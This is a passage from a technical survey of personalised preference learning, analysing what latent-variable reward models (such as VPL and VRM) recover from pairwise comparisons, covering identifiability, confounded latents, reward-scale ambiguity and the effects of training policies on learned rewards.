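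### What the objective rewards

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the Bradley–Terry loss measures for a reward r with no latent. Let ω be the true probability that one answer beats another in the data, and $P_r$ the model's prediction. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + K\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega \,\|\, P_r\big)\Big]$$

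where C and K do not depend on r, and the average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. The reward affects the loss only through predicted probabilities, and only on pairs that somebody compared. Adding a latent does not change this much: z enters the likelihood part of the ELBO only through the choices it helps to predict.

Different latents can give identical predictions. If we reverse the sign of every z and let the decoder undo the reversal, no prediction changes. This is harmless because both latents contain the same information. Latents whose predictions only nearly match can differ in more serious ways. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied classifiers and language models that score each label by the dot product of an input vector and a label vector (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025). If two such models give exactly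 the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their representations differ only by a linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are merely close. In their construction, they rearrange the label vectors, move the inputs along with them, and then lengthen the label vectors. Both models become almost certain of the same label for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero, but no linear transformation connects their representations.

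They found similar mismatches between image classifiers that performed equally well. However, their construction relies on near-certain predictions, and people's choices are noisy. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probability ratios vary. Models that are close by this measure must have similar representations.

The premise that the objective favours no particular representation needs the most qualification, because the KL penalty favours latents that take few bits to encode relative to the accuracy they add. This bias has no connection to what the designers intended.

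### Equal bounds, different latents

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, gave names to the ELBO's two terms. The distortion D is the average negative log-likelihood, and the rate R is the average KL penalty, so that ELBO = −(D + R). If H is the entropy of the data X, then

$$H - D \;\le\; I(X; Z) \;\le\; R$$

A flexible enough model can reach any point on the line D = H − R, and every point on that line has the same ELBO. At one end, the rate R is zero and the decoder models the data without using z. At the other end, z determines the data completely.

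Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. A model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, although its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion while holding the rate near 0.5 nats. It fitted the data equally well, and its latent formed two clusters that matched the hidden variable.

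On handwritten digits, they trained one architecture at several KL weights:

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | ELBO | What the decoder reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | An unrelated digit |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |

The models at β = 1.10 and β = 1.0 have almost the same ELBO, although only one uses its latent variable. Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

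An exact tie requires a decoder that can match the data without z. A reward decoder cannot match the pattern across one person's choices without z, so the textbook ELBO favours an informative latent when there are enough choices per user. But a target rate would not determine what the latent contains. The binary experiment had only one hidden variable, whereas a user's context also reveals topics, language and writing style, and information about any of these could take up half a nat.

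An empty latent is the easiest failure to detect, since its rate is near zero. Other latents carry information that the reward does not need. One model in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had 91% active units and almost no gain in accuracy. Replacing z with another user's latent should expose such cases. A latent that improves predictions by encoding a correlate of the preference is harder to detect. Its rate is well above zero, its units are active, and predictions get worse without it, so it passes every test for collapse.

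### A latent that learns "medical"

Suppose half of a service's users have asked it medical questions and the other half have asked about programming. Everyone also asks for general advice, on topics such as diet or money, and some users prefer cautious answers while others prefer blunt ones. Nine in ten of the medical group prefer caution, nine in ten of the programming group prefer bluntness, and each user chooses the style they prefer 90% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of predicting users' choices between a cautious and a blunt answer.

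| What the latent records | All users | Medical group, prefers bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the user asked medical questions | 82% | 10% |
| The user's actual taste | 90% | 90% |

The topic latent achieves 32 of the 40 points that personalisation could add, but for the minority of the medical group who want blunt answers, it is far worse than no personalisation. On medical questions themselves, the prompt already reveals the topic, so even a user-blind model would learn to favour caution. The latent was supposed to correct this for people who want blunt medical answers, but it cannot because it records only the topic.

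An exact posterior would use the topic and the choices together. If someone in the medical group picks the blunt answer in one relevant pair, the odds that they prefer caution fall from 9:1 to even. A second blunt choice makes the odds 9:1 that they prefer bluntness. A latent that combines the two sources does achieve a higher likelihood, but only slightly higher when contexts are short. With one relevant pair per context, the topic alone improves the expected log-likelihood by 0.22 nats per disputed pair, and the topic plus the choice improves it by 0.28. Accuracy is 82% in both cases. The topic is also probably easier to learn, because every medical pair in the context reveals it, whereas the person's taste shows only in the difference between the two answers in a pair.

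VPL's original benchmark could not have exposed this failure. In its two-type version, the simulated users all label pairs from the same survey, so a pair's topic carries no information about the user's type.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, illustrate the same problem with medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers full of jargon. Expertise is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the question and the choice. They tested the effect of confounding on a reward model using a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with synthetic labels added so that every pair had a choice under both objectives. They gave the model each annotator's objective as an input and varied how often the type of prompt matched it.

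| Training prompts that match the objective | Standard model, matching / swapped prompts | Adversarial model, matching / swapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% / 60.0% | 66.3% / 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% / 55.9% | 68.4% / 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% / 54.9% | 68.4% / 53.5% |

The adversarial model has a separate output for each objective and is trained to keep information about the annotator's objective out of the shared representation. It helped as long as some training prompts broke the pattern, but when none did, it performed slightly worse than the standard model on swapped prompts. A test set drawn like the fully confounded training data would contain only matching prompts, so models trained on that data would appear as good as the others.

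These models received the true objective, which a latent-variable model would have to infer. So the decoder can misuse even a perfectly accurate latent if it was trained on that latent with only one kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for changing the data by having users judge randomly assigned prompts, so that the topic no longer predicts their taste.

Another response is to remove the correlate from the representation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for features of text, given an observed marker of the unwanted feature, such as length. It proves that a model can recover all the latents that are independent of the marker, up to an invertible transformation, if the marker has enough influence. The independence condition is a problem for user latents. If the marker is "asks medical questions",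 the user's taste for caution also depends on it, so the method would discard that preference along with the correlate.

Ng and colleagues also prove a version that needs no marker and recovers the factors that all annotators share. It assumes that rewards are linear and that no spurious factor is common to all annotators, because nothing in the data would separate such a factor from a genuine one. The result suits a shared reward model better than a personalised one, since a user latent is meant to capture how people differ.

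### When the model itself is wrong

In the medical example, a good enough encoder could still find the right answer. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt considers cases where no setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution. His simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from. More data would fix overfitting, but more data from the same part of the curve will not help here.

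The problem is worse for latent variables such as a person's utility, because they seem to have a true value even when the model is wrong. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers consumers' utilities from the drinks they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The model may then attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that correlates with it. Its estimates of people's utilities may also become less certain, or the utilities of different drinks may move closer together so that chance explains more of the choices. Each of these changes can improve predictions while distorting the inferred utilities.

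A user latent has the same weakness. Suppose someone prefers short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk, choosing accordingly 90% of the time in each setting, and nobody records the device. If half the choices come from each setting, the best fixed latent is zero, meaning indifference to length. If three quarters come from the phone, the user picks the short answer 70% of the time, and the latent indicates a mild preference for short answers. Neither value describes the person in either setting. Pukdee and colleagues' formula implies that when no shared reward fits all the choices, the best-fitting one likewise depends on which pairs the dataset compares.

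Steinhardt proposes judging a latent by whether it supports good predictions across many counterfactual situations, including interventions, instead of on one test distribution. He admits it is unclear how to train for this, because nobody observes the counterfactuals. A later work, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), turns to active tests of users for a similar reason. Under passive observation, a biased user in one environment can look the same as an unbiased user in a rescaled environment.

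One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that the problem is limited data, since even a well-specified model can go wrong when it has too little. The medical example supports this. A latent can lose its meaning because the model is misspecified or because contexts are short and their topics are confounded.

Another reader replied that if a straight line did not fit, a capable learner would try other models until one did. Some evidence supports using richer models. *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* found that larger models often recovered more of the true latents in synthetic and semi-synthetic data. For the phone user, a model with a separate latent for each session could help if each session contained several choices. But a better fit is evidence only about a model's predictions, and a richer model can achieve that fit in more ways.

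A more ambitious reply is to look for latents that any good model would have to contain in some form. *Natural Latents* studies when one agent's latents must be a function of another's, given that both agents' models make the same predictions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives two conditions. The latent must approximately account for the dependence between two parts of the data, and either part alone must be enough to estimate the latent. For example, if the two parts are two sets of 100 rolls of the same die, the die's bias meets both conditions.

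For a user, the two parts could be two halves of the person's choices. "Medical" fails the first condition because the person's taste still links the halves once the topic is known. Taste fails the second condition if each half has only one or two relevant pairs. This reply is therefore most promising for users with long histories, and not very promising for the eight-pair contexts that VPL relies on.

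### VRM's objective weights

VRM's objective weights, w, are meant to represent how much a judge cares about criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues reason that the preferred answer's scores on these criteria implicitly contain the judge's priorities. They therefore normalise the scores, apply a softmax to turn them into shares that add up to one, and add a loss that pulls the weights toward these shares.

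The scores describe the answer, however. Suppose that, after normalisation, the preferred answer scores +1 on honesty and 0 on instruction-following, truthfulness and helpfulness. The rejected answer has the same scores except for −1 on helpfulness. The two answers differ only in helpfulness, so if any of the criteria decided the choice, it was helpfulness. But the training target gives honesty a weight of 48% and helpfulness 17%, because it is calculated from the preferred answer alone. Averaged over many prompts, such targets may contain some information about priorities, since judges tend to pick answers that are strong on what they value. They also reflect what chatbots are good at on each type of prompt.

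The criteria are hard to separate. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that VRM uses, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained ordinary reward models on subsets of UltraFeedback, using simulated choices that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. When the two criteria had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, accuracy was 67.8% on test pairs similar to that data but 59.7% on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

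Removing this supervision, an extra loss, caused no noticeable drop in VRM's accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can discover higher-level factors by itself, but the result is equally consistent with the decoder hardly needing the weights, w. The weights depend only on the prompt, which the encoder for the other latent, the answer's features, also receives. Anything useful in the weights could therefore reach the decoder through the features. Replacing w with a draw from its prior would distinguish the two explanations.

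Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a model's error on new data in terms of its training error and the distance of its latents from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over N training pairs,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}_i + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln N + 8}{2N-1}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ adds up the divergences for the weights and for the features of both answers in pair i. Such bounds usually tighten as the data grow. This one contains a separate KL term for every pair, so if the average is k nats, the square root approaches $\sqrt{k/2}$ however large N becomes. At k = 2 the bound only states that the error is at most 100%.

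For every value of k, the bound on VRM's error is at least 50%, so the theorem can never guarantee that VRM beats random guessing, even if it does in practice. The square root is smallest when the latents carry no information, but then the model can only guess, and its error is 50%. Under the prior, the features of both answers have the same distribution, so the model ranks a pair correctly at most half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving the latents away from the prior can change the error on pair i by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_i/2}$. The average training error is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \sqrt{k/2}$, and adding the square root brings the bound back to at least one half.

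VRM does well in practice. The table compares it with an ordinary reward model, and also compares policies trained on each with PPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4o prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | VRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cleaned UltraFeedback | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy, safety pairs in RewardBench | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 50.4% |
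| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 65.5% |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 84.0% |

These gains are good evidence that VRM predicts better and provides a more useful training signal on these benchmarks, but weak evidence about human priorities. GPT-4 annotated the training data and GPT-4o judged the policies, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with one family of models. The noise in the latents may also regularise the model, which would improve accuracy even if the weights w had no interpretation.

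### When the latent's meaning does not matter

For someone who only wants good predictions, a latent that raises accuracy on disputed pairs from 50% to 82% is useful whether it encodes caution or an interest in medicine. Steinhardt accepts this for prediction, noting that a model with a latent can always be rewritten as one that maps inputs directly to outputs, and that economists use such "reduced-form" models when they don't need the latent.

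The reply is sound if future users resemble the training users, ask similar questions, and use the system only to compare similar answers. In that case, average accuracy on held-out users is the right measure, though the blunt minority in the medical example could still reasonably complain.

A latent that records topic instead of taste fails when the population changes. Suppose a hospital adopts the service, and only 20% of its doctors prefer cautious answers. Because the doctors ask medical questions, the topic latent treats nearly all of them as cautious, and its accuracy on disputed pairs falls to 26%. A latent that recorded taste would still achieve 90%. Training a policy causes a related problem, because the policy produces answers unlike those that people compared.

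The latent's meaning also matters when people set it by hand or read it to audit the system. An operator who moves a latent toward "cautious" may be moving it toward "asks medical questions", and the system might start to favour clinical vocabulary as well as caution. An auditor who reads the latent to check what the system has inferred about a person may record a preference for caution that the person does not have, and miss that the system has stored an interest in medical matters.

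## What pairwise choices cannot reveal about a latent

In the medical example, more choices per user would eventually have separated taste from topic. Other questions about a latent cannot be answered with any number of choices, because different answers to them predict exactly the same choices.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would allow only one value of it. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define this for a latent-variable model with parameters θ and observed data x:

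$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta'$$

Deep latent-variable models rarely satisfy this definition, so researchers usually ask for identifiability up to changes they consider harmless, such as reordering the latent's dimensions.

### Different rewards, identical choices

Poddar and colleagues point out that rewards of 100 and 50 for two outputs fit a user's choices exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference. In language-model datasets, people compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the rewards for each combination of prompt and user without changing the predicted choices. The choices therefore cannot show which of two users is more satisfied with the same answer.

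The next ambiguity concerns the latent itself. Suppose a reward is $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, where $f_1$ measures an answer's detail, $f_2$ measures its caution, and the weights belong to one user. The same reward can be written as

$$w_1 (f_1 + f_2) + (w_2 - w_1) f_2$$

A user who values detail and caution equally, with weights (2, 2), has weights (2, 0) in this version and seems not to care about caution. A user who wants only detail goes from (2, 0) to (2, −2) and seems to dislike caution. In general, for any invertible matrix M, replacing f with $Mf$ and w with $(M^{-1})^\top w$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A single coordinate of w therefore has no fixed meaning, but the whole vector still describes the user as well as before when used with the matching features.

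The prior rules out some of these changes. Stretching one dimension of z would move the latents away from a standard Gaussian and raise the KL penalty. But rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, and as Khemakhem and colleagues point out, the decoder can undo the rotation as its first step. At β = 0, which VPL used on UltraFeedback-P, stretching isn't penalized either.

A prior that is not symmetric under rotation does not solve the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies whether a model can learn a latent in which each dimension follows one underlying factor, without labels for the factors. It proves that for any prior with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many invertible functions mix every dimension into every other and leave the distribution of z unchanged.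 One such function converts each dimension to a Gaussian, rotates the result, and converts back. The models with mixed and unmixed latents give the data the same distribution, so the data provide no evidence for one over the other.

A method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how often that happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that the measures of success do not always agree. Someone who trains the same reward model twice should therefore not expect dimension 7 of the user latent to mean the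 same thing both times.

### Reward scale across users

Adding an arbitrary constant shifts rewards without changing the gaps between them, so it cannot explain why VPL's rewards had such different scales for different values of z. When choices are noisy, the Bradley–Terry formula determines the size of those gaps.

But the gap measures a preference relative to the noise in that person's choices. Someone with a strong preference who answers carelessly can get a smaller gap than someone with a weak preference who answers consistently. If the choices are perfectly consistent, a larger gap always fits better, so its size depends on regularisation and when training stops. The simulated users in Poddar and colleagues' maze preferred whichever position was closer to their goal, so perfect consistency may explain much of the variation there.

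When one policy is trained for every value of z, the differences in reward scale can let the values with large rewards dominate its training. These differences also mean that designers can't compare raw rewards to find the outputs on which people disagree most.

VPL's repair was to use the Borda count for one kind of user. For output a, averaged over other outputs b, this is

$$\tilde r(a, z) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma\big(r(a,z) - r(b,z)\big)\big]$$

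Subtracting one reward from another removes any constant added to both, and converting the difference to a probability limits the effect of scale. If a user's raw rewards for three outputs are 0, 1 and 2, the new rewards are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81. If the raw rewards are 0, 10 and 20, the new ones are almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 1. The conversion reduces a tenfold difference in range to a factor of about 1.6.

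In the maze, this repair led to more successful policies than raw rewards or two simpler kinds of normalisation. One of those, dividing each reward by the average reward for the same z, failed badly, possibly because of the arbitrary constant. Dividing rewards of 100 and 50 by their average gives 1.33 and 0.67. Rewards of −50 and −100 fit the same choices, but dividing them by their average gives 0.67 and 1.33, which reverses the ranking.

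The repair makes rewards comparable between people by convention. In the college example, one student might gain ten units from hearing about the Pell Grant while another loses one. If both choose with perfect consistency, their repaired rewards will cover the same range. Giving everyone the same range may be a defensible policy, but the choices provide no evidence that the true ranges are equal.

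The repaired rewards also depend on which outputs b are sampled. Suppose nine of ten are near-copies of one answer and the tenth is terrible. For a perfectly consistent user, an output slightly better than the copies scores 1.0 and one slightly worse scores 0.1.

### Mean and variance

The spread of utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues predict for each answer can take the form of a mean and a variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons do not determine both. If the utility of answer i is Gaussian with mean $r_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, then

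$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict that the first answer wins 76% of the time, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. A predicted variance of 100 is therefore not, by itself, a sign of strong disagreement.

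The proof does not settle whether comparisons can show that one answer is more contested than another. Once the level and the unit are set by convention, n answers to a prompt have 2n − 2 unknown values, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. By this count, people would have to compare at least four answers to the same prompt, unless the model can use information from other prompts.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two anchor labels per answer, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

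$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{t_1 - t_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,t_1$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds 0 for 84% of people and 1 for 50% has $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. An answer that exceeds 0 for 69% and 1 for 50% also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2.

Existing preference datasets often lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them from scores given by another reward model or by a judge, usually a language model. They set the thresholds at two quantiles of the scores. Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. However, the theorem requires the share of people for whom an answer exceeds each threshold, and a single score per answer shows only whether that score exceeds it. The fitted variance may therefore partly reflect how hard the score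 is to predict from the text.

### Reward, attention and habit

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good. They may also split evenly because one answer is much better in a way that few of them notice, such as the absence of a subtle bug. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

$$\ell_{ij} = d_{ij} + a_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

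Here $R$ is the reward the person would assign after considering everything relevant, $a_{ij} \ge 0$ is the attention they give the comparison, and $d_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as picking the answer shown first.

Comparisons alone cannot separate rewards, attention and default tendencies. For any rewards $v$ and attention levels $a_{ij}$, setting $d_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - a_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$ makes the model fit every choice probability exactly. Assuming no default tendencies helps only a little, because any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority does still fit, with $a_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(v_i - v_j)$.

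A Bradley–Terry model does not account for the problem and can get the ranking wrong. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but A is hard to compare with either. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers the better option in every pair. But when all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards have the same order as the summed win rates, which are 1.28 for B and 1.20 for A, so the model ranks B first.

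This ambiguity also affects personalisation. Suppose two users each pick the more secure program 60% of the time, one because security matters little to them and the other because they rarely notice the security flaw in the other program. A user latent inferred from their choices would represent both users as having a weak preference for security.

One partial check is to add up the log-odds of the choices around loops, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. A single reward can explain the choices only if every sum is zero. Xing found sums further from zero than sampling noise would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Uneven attention would cause this, but so would pooling people with different tastes. Passing the check also proves little, because a habit of favouring familiar formats can act exactly like an additional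 reward and leave the sums at zero.

Better collection methods can remove some of the ambiguity. Showing each pair in both orders reveals a tendency to pick the first answer, but not a habit that depends on the answers themselves. More labels of the same kind help less than expected. Even when the labelers' level of attention is known, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better.

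### What would restore identifiability

The most general theorem, from Khemakhem and colleagues, uses an auxiliary observed variable u, such as a class label or a time. The prior on z depends on u, and the dimensions of z are independent given u. A rotation that leaves the Gaussian for one value of u unchanged will generally distort the distributions for other values, so the data can rule out the rotation.

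If the means and variances of n Gaussian dimensions both depend on u, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u with sufficiently different effects. If only the means depend on u, the recovered latents may still be a rotation of the true ones. The decoder must also map different latents to different data. Under these and some technical conditions, the model recovers each dimension up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear change of scale. In a simulation with five dimensions and 40 values of u, the recovered latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants failed to recover them.

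For preference data, u could be a person's profession. Choices would then have to depend on profession only through the latent, and this condition fails if doctors notice medical errors that others miss. Among people in the same profession, a taste for detail would have to be independent of a taste for caution. A latent with 1,024 dimensions would need 2,049 professions. The theorem also requires at least as many observed dimensions as latent ones, but VPL infers its latent from at most eight choices.

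The theorem would not cover even a small latent, because choices are binary. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that identifiability is still achievable with discrete data.

Absolute ratings are easy to collect and can supply the level and unit that comparisons lack, but only if people use the rating scale in the same way. One person's 7 may be another's 9. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each rules out some rewards that the other allows.

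Response times provide similar information and are easier to collect, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one annotator's choices, because some people read faster than others. It then fits rewards whose gaps follow that ranking. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, this implies that they prefer B to C. On synthetic data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. However, a ranking within one annotator's choices doesn't show how that person's scale compares with anyone else's. A choice may also be slow because a large difference was hard to find.

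**Shared questions.** If all users label the same pairs, designers can describe each user by the log-odds of their choices on those pairs. These coordinates have a fixed meaning across users and training runs. The method works only if the pairs cover the ways people differ and everyone understands them the same way. A short survey at sign-up could collect these labels.

If designers know which group each user belongs to, they can train one dimension of the latent to predict group membership. That dimension then has a known meaning, but it represents a preference only if the group's members share that preference.

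**Restricted reward forms.** If the features f are known measurements, such as length or a caution score, mixing them changes the model, so only the weights w remain to be inferred. The choices can determine these weights only if the compared answers differ in enough ways. If the more detailed answer is always more cautious by the same amount, the choices determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$. The features must also include everything people care about, which is hard to guarantee for free-form text.

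### When diverse users help

Systems such as LoRe and PReF learn the shared features from data, so they need users with varied preferences. If every user gives detail and caution equal weight, the choices reveal only the sum of the two features. The system then could not serve a new user who wants detailed but blunt answers.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this as the condition that the users' weights span every direction in which an error in the shared features could change some user's best answer. The condition holds if the average of $w_u w_u^\top$ has full rank, which for K features requires at least K users with linearly independent weights.

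When the diversity condition holds, a learner that repeatedly refits the model and acts on its current estimate has bounded regret, meaning that the total reward it loses by recommending wrong answers stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang also states that when the condition fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically, so that diversity is necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

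The claim that the diversity condition is necessary does not follow from the assumptions as stated. Kang assumes that the set of candidate models is closed and bounded, and that in each model every user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The condition could fail only if candidates with arbitrarily close rewards for every user could have different best answers. The fixed margin makes this impossible, so the condition always holds and the lower bound never applies. Kang's theorem on learning from a fixed dataset is consistent with this, since it proves the fast rate without assuming diversity.

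Kang's main simulation has ten users and ten features and satisfies the diversity condition. Regret levelled off early, as predicted, but the simulation does not test what happens without diversity. The argument about detail and caution still holds, and it matters most for new users, whom Kang's theorems do not cover because they assume a fixed set of users. Even with diversity, the features have no fixed meanings, since any invertible mixing of them fits equally well.

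### If only behaviour matters

A natural reply is that two rewards leading to the same behaviour are equally good, so most of these ambiguities are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give this an exact form. Let $F(R)$ be the data that a reward R would generate, and let $G(R)$ be what the designers want from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$F(R_1) = F(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; G(R_1) = G(R_2)$$

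for all pairs of rewards. The arbitrary constant for each prompt passes this test, because it does not change which answer to that prompt is best. A rotated latent passes too, as long as the encoder, decoder and policy all use the same rotation.

Differences in scale are harmless only if the policy simply maximises reward. RLHF also penalises distance from the starting model, and the best policy then chooses answers in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. With τ = 1 and two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the policy chooses the better answer 73% of the time if the gap in reward is one point, and 95% of the time if it is three. Two people who care equally can therefore get different behaviour because one answered more consistently. Scale also matters whenever a single decision has to serve several people.

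Risk is another exception. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 1 but fails 10% of the time, while a safe alternative is worth 0. If failure is worth −5, the action averages 0.4 and is the better choice. If failure is worth −20, the action averages −1.1 and the safe alternative is better. Someone who compares the three outcomes in pairs without error makes the same choices in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues show that choices with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order of the rewards. But this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and people's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

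The reply also fails when the environment changes. Comparisons do not constrain rewards for events that were impossible in the training environment, so two reward functions can agree throughout training and disagree in a new environment. Demonstrations of good behaviour can constrain rewards even less. If rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, and the new environment changes the probabilities of those outcomes, a reward function that explains the demonstrations perfectly can take almost any value there.

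Xing's ambiguity fails the test even when the situation stays the same. If default tendencies are unrestricted, the same choices fit rewards that rank the answers in opposite orders, and policies trained on those rewards would give people different answers.

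## What happens when a policy is trained on a latent reward

Faults that barely affect a reward model's accuracy can do much more damage once developers train a policy on the model, because training pushes the policy toward answers the model overrates.

Suppose true rewards follow a standard Gaussian, and one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the model overrate it by ten points. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy on pairs falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest model reward, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is flawed, in which case the program would almost certainly keep a flawed one.

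The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not distinguish good answers from overrated ones. With penalty coefficient τ, the best policy weights the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where r is the answer's reward. Overrating an answer by δ points therefore multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. For a one-point error, that factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

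A user latent can enlarge such errors. If the reward is $r_0(y) + z f(y)$ and the network's value of $f$ is wrong by $e$ for some answer, the reward is wrong by $ze$, so the users with the strongest preferences get the largest errors. Errors can also grow outside the range of the comparisons. For example, the model may learn a latent for "likes detail" from comparisons between answers of 100 to 400 words, in which the longer answer usually won. The reward may then keep rising with length to 3,000 words and beyond, even though no comparison included answers that long.

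### Latents that no user has

VPL trains its policy on latents drawn from the prior, which prepares the policy for real users only if their latents roughly follow that prior. The KL penalty includes a term that measures this mismatch, $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$, but when β is near zero almost nothing keeps that term small.

In an extreme case with two types of user and a one-dimensional latent, the encoder might place the types at +5 and −5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about one draw in 400,000 from a standard Gaussian lands within three standard deviations of either type, so the policy would spend nearly all its training on values of z that no user has. The reward decoder was not trained on those values, so its rewards there are extrapolations. The policy would learn to maximize them with the same weights that later serve real users.

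With many dimensions, a mismatch can arise even at β = 1. Draws from a 1,024-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 32 units from the origin. Suppose users differ on only ten dimensions, and the encoder returns the prior on the rest. Samples from the encoder's output also lie about 32 units out, so they match the prior. But if the program instead uses the encoder's mean, to give each user stable behaviour, the users' latent vectors lie about three units from the origin, where prior draws essentially never fall. This does no harm if the policy has learned to ignore the unused dimensions.

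A simple remedy is to train the policy on latents that the encoder produced for the training users, with some prior draws mixed in to cover new users. One can check for a mismatch by training a classifier to distinguish the encoder's samples from prior draws. If the classifier does no better than chance on new samples, the two distributions are probably close.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. VPL's policies worked in simulated control tasks, but its language-model settings, with β at or near zero, carry more risk.

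### One policy for everyone

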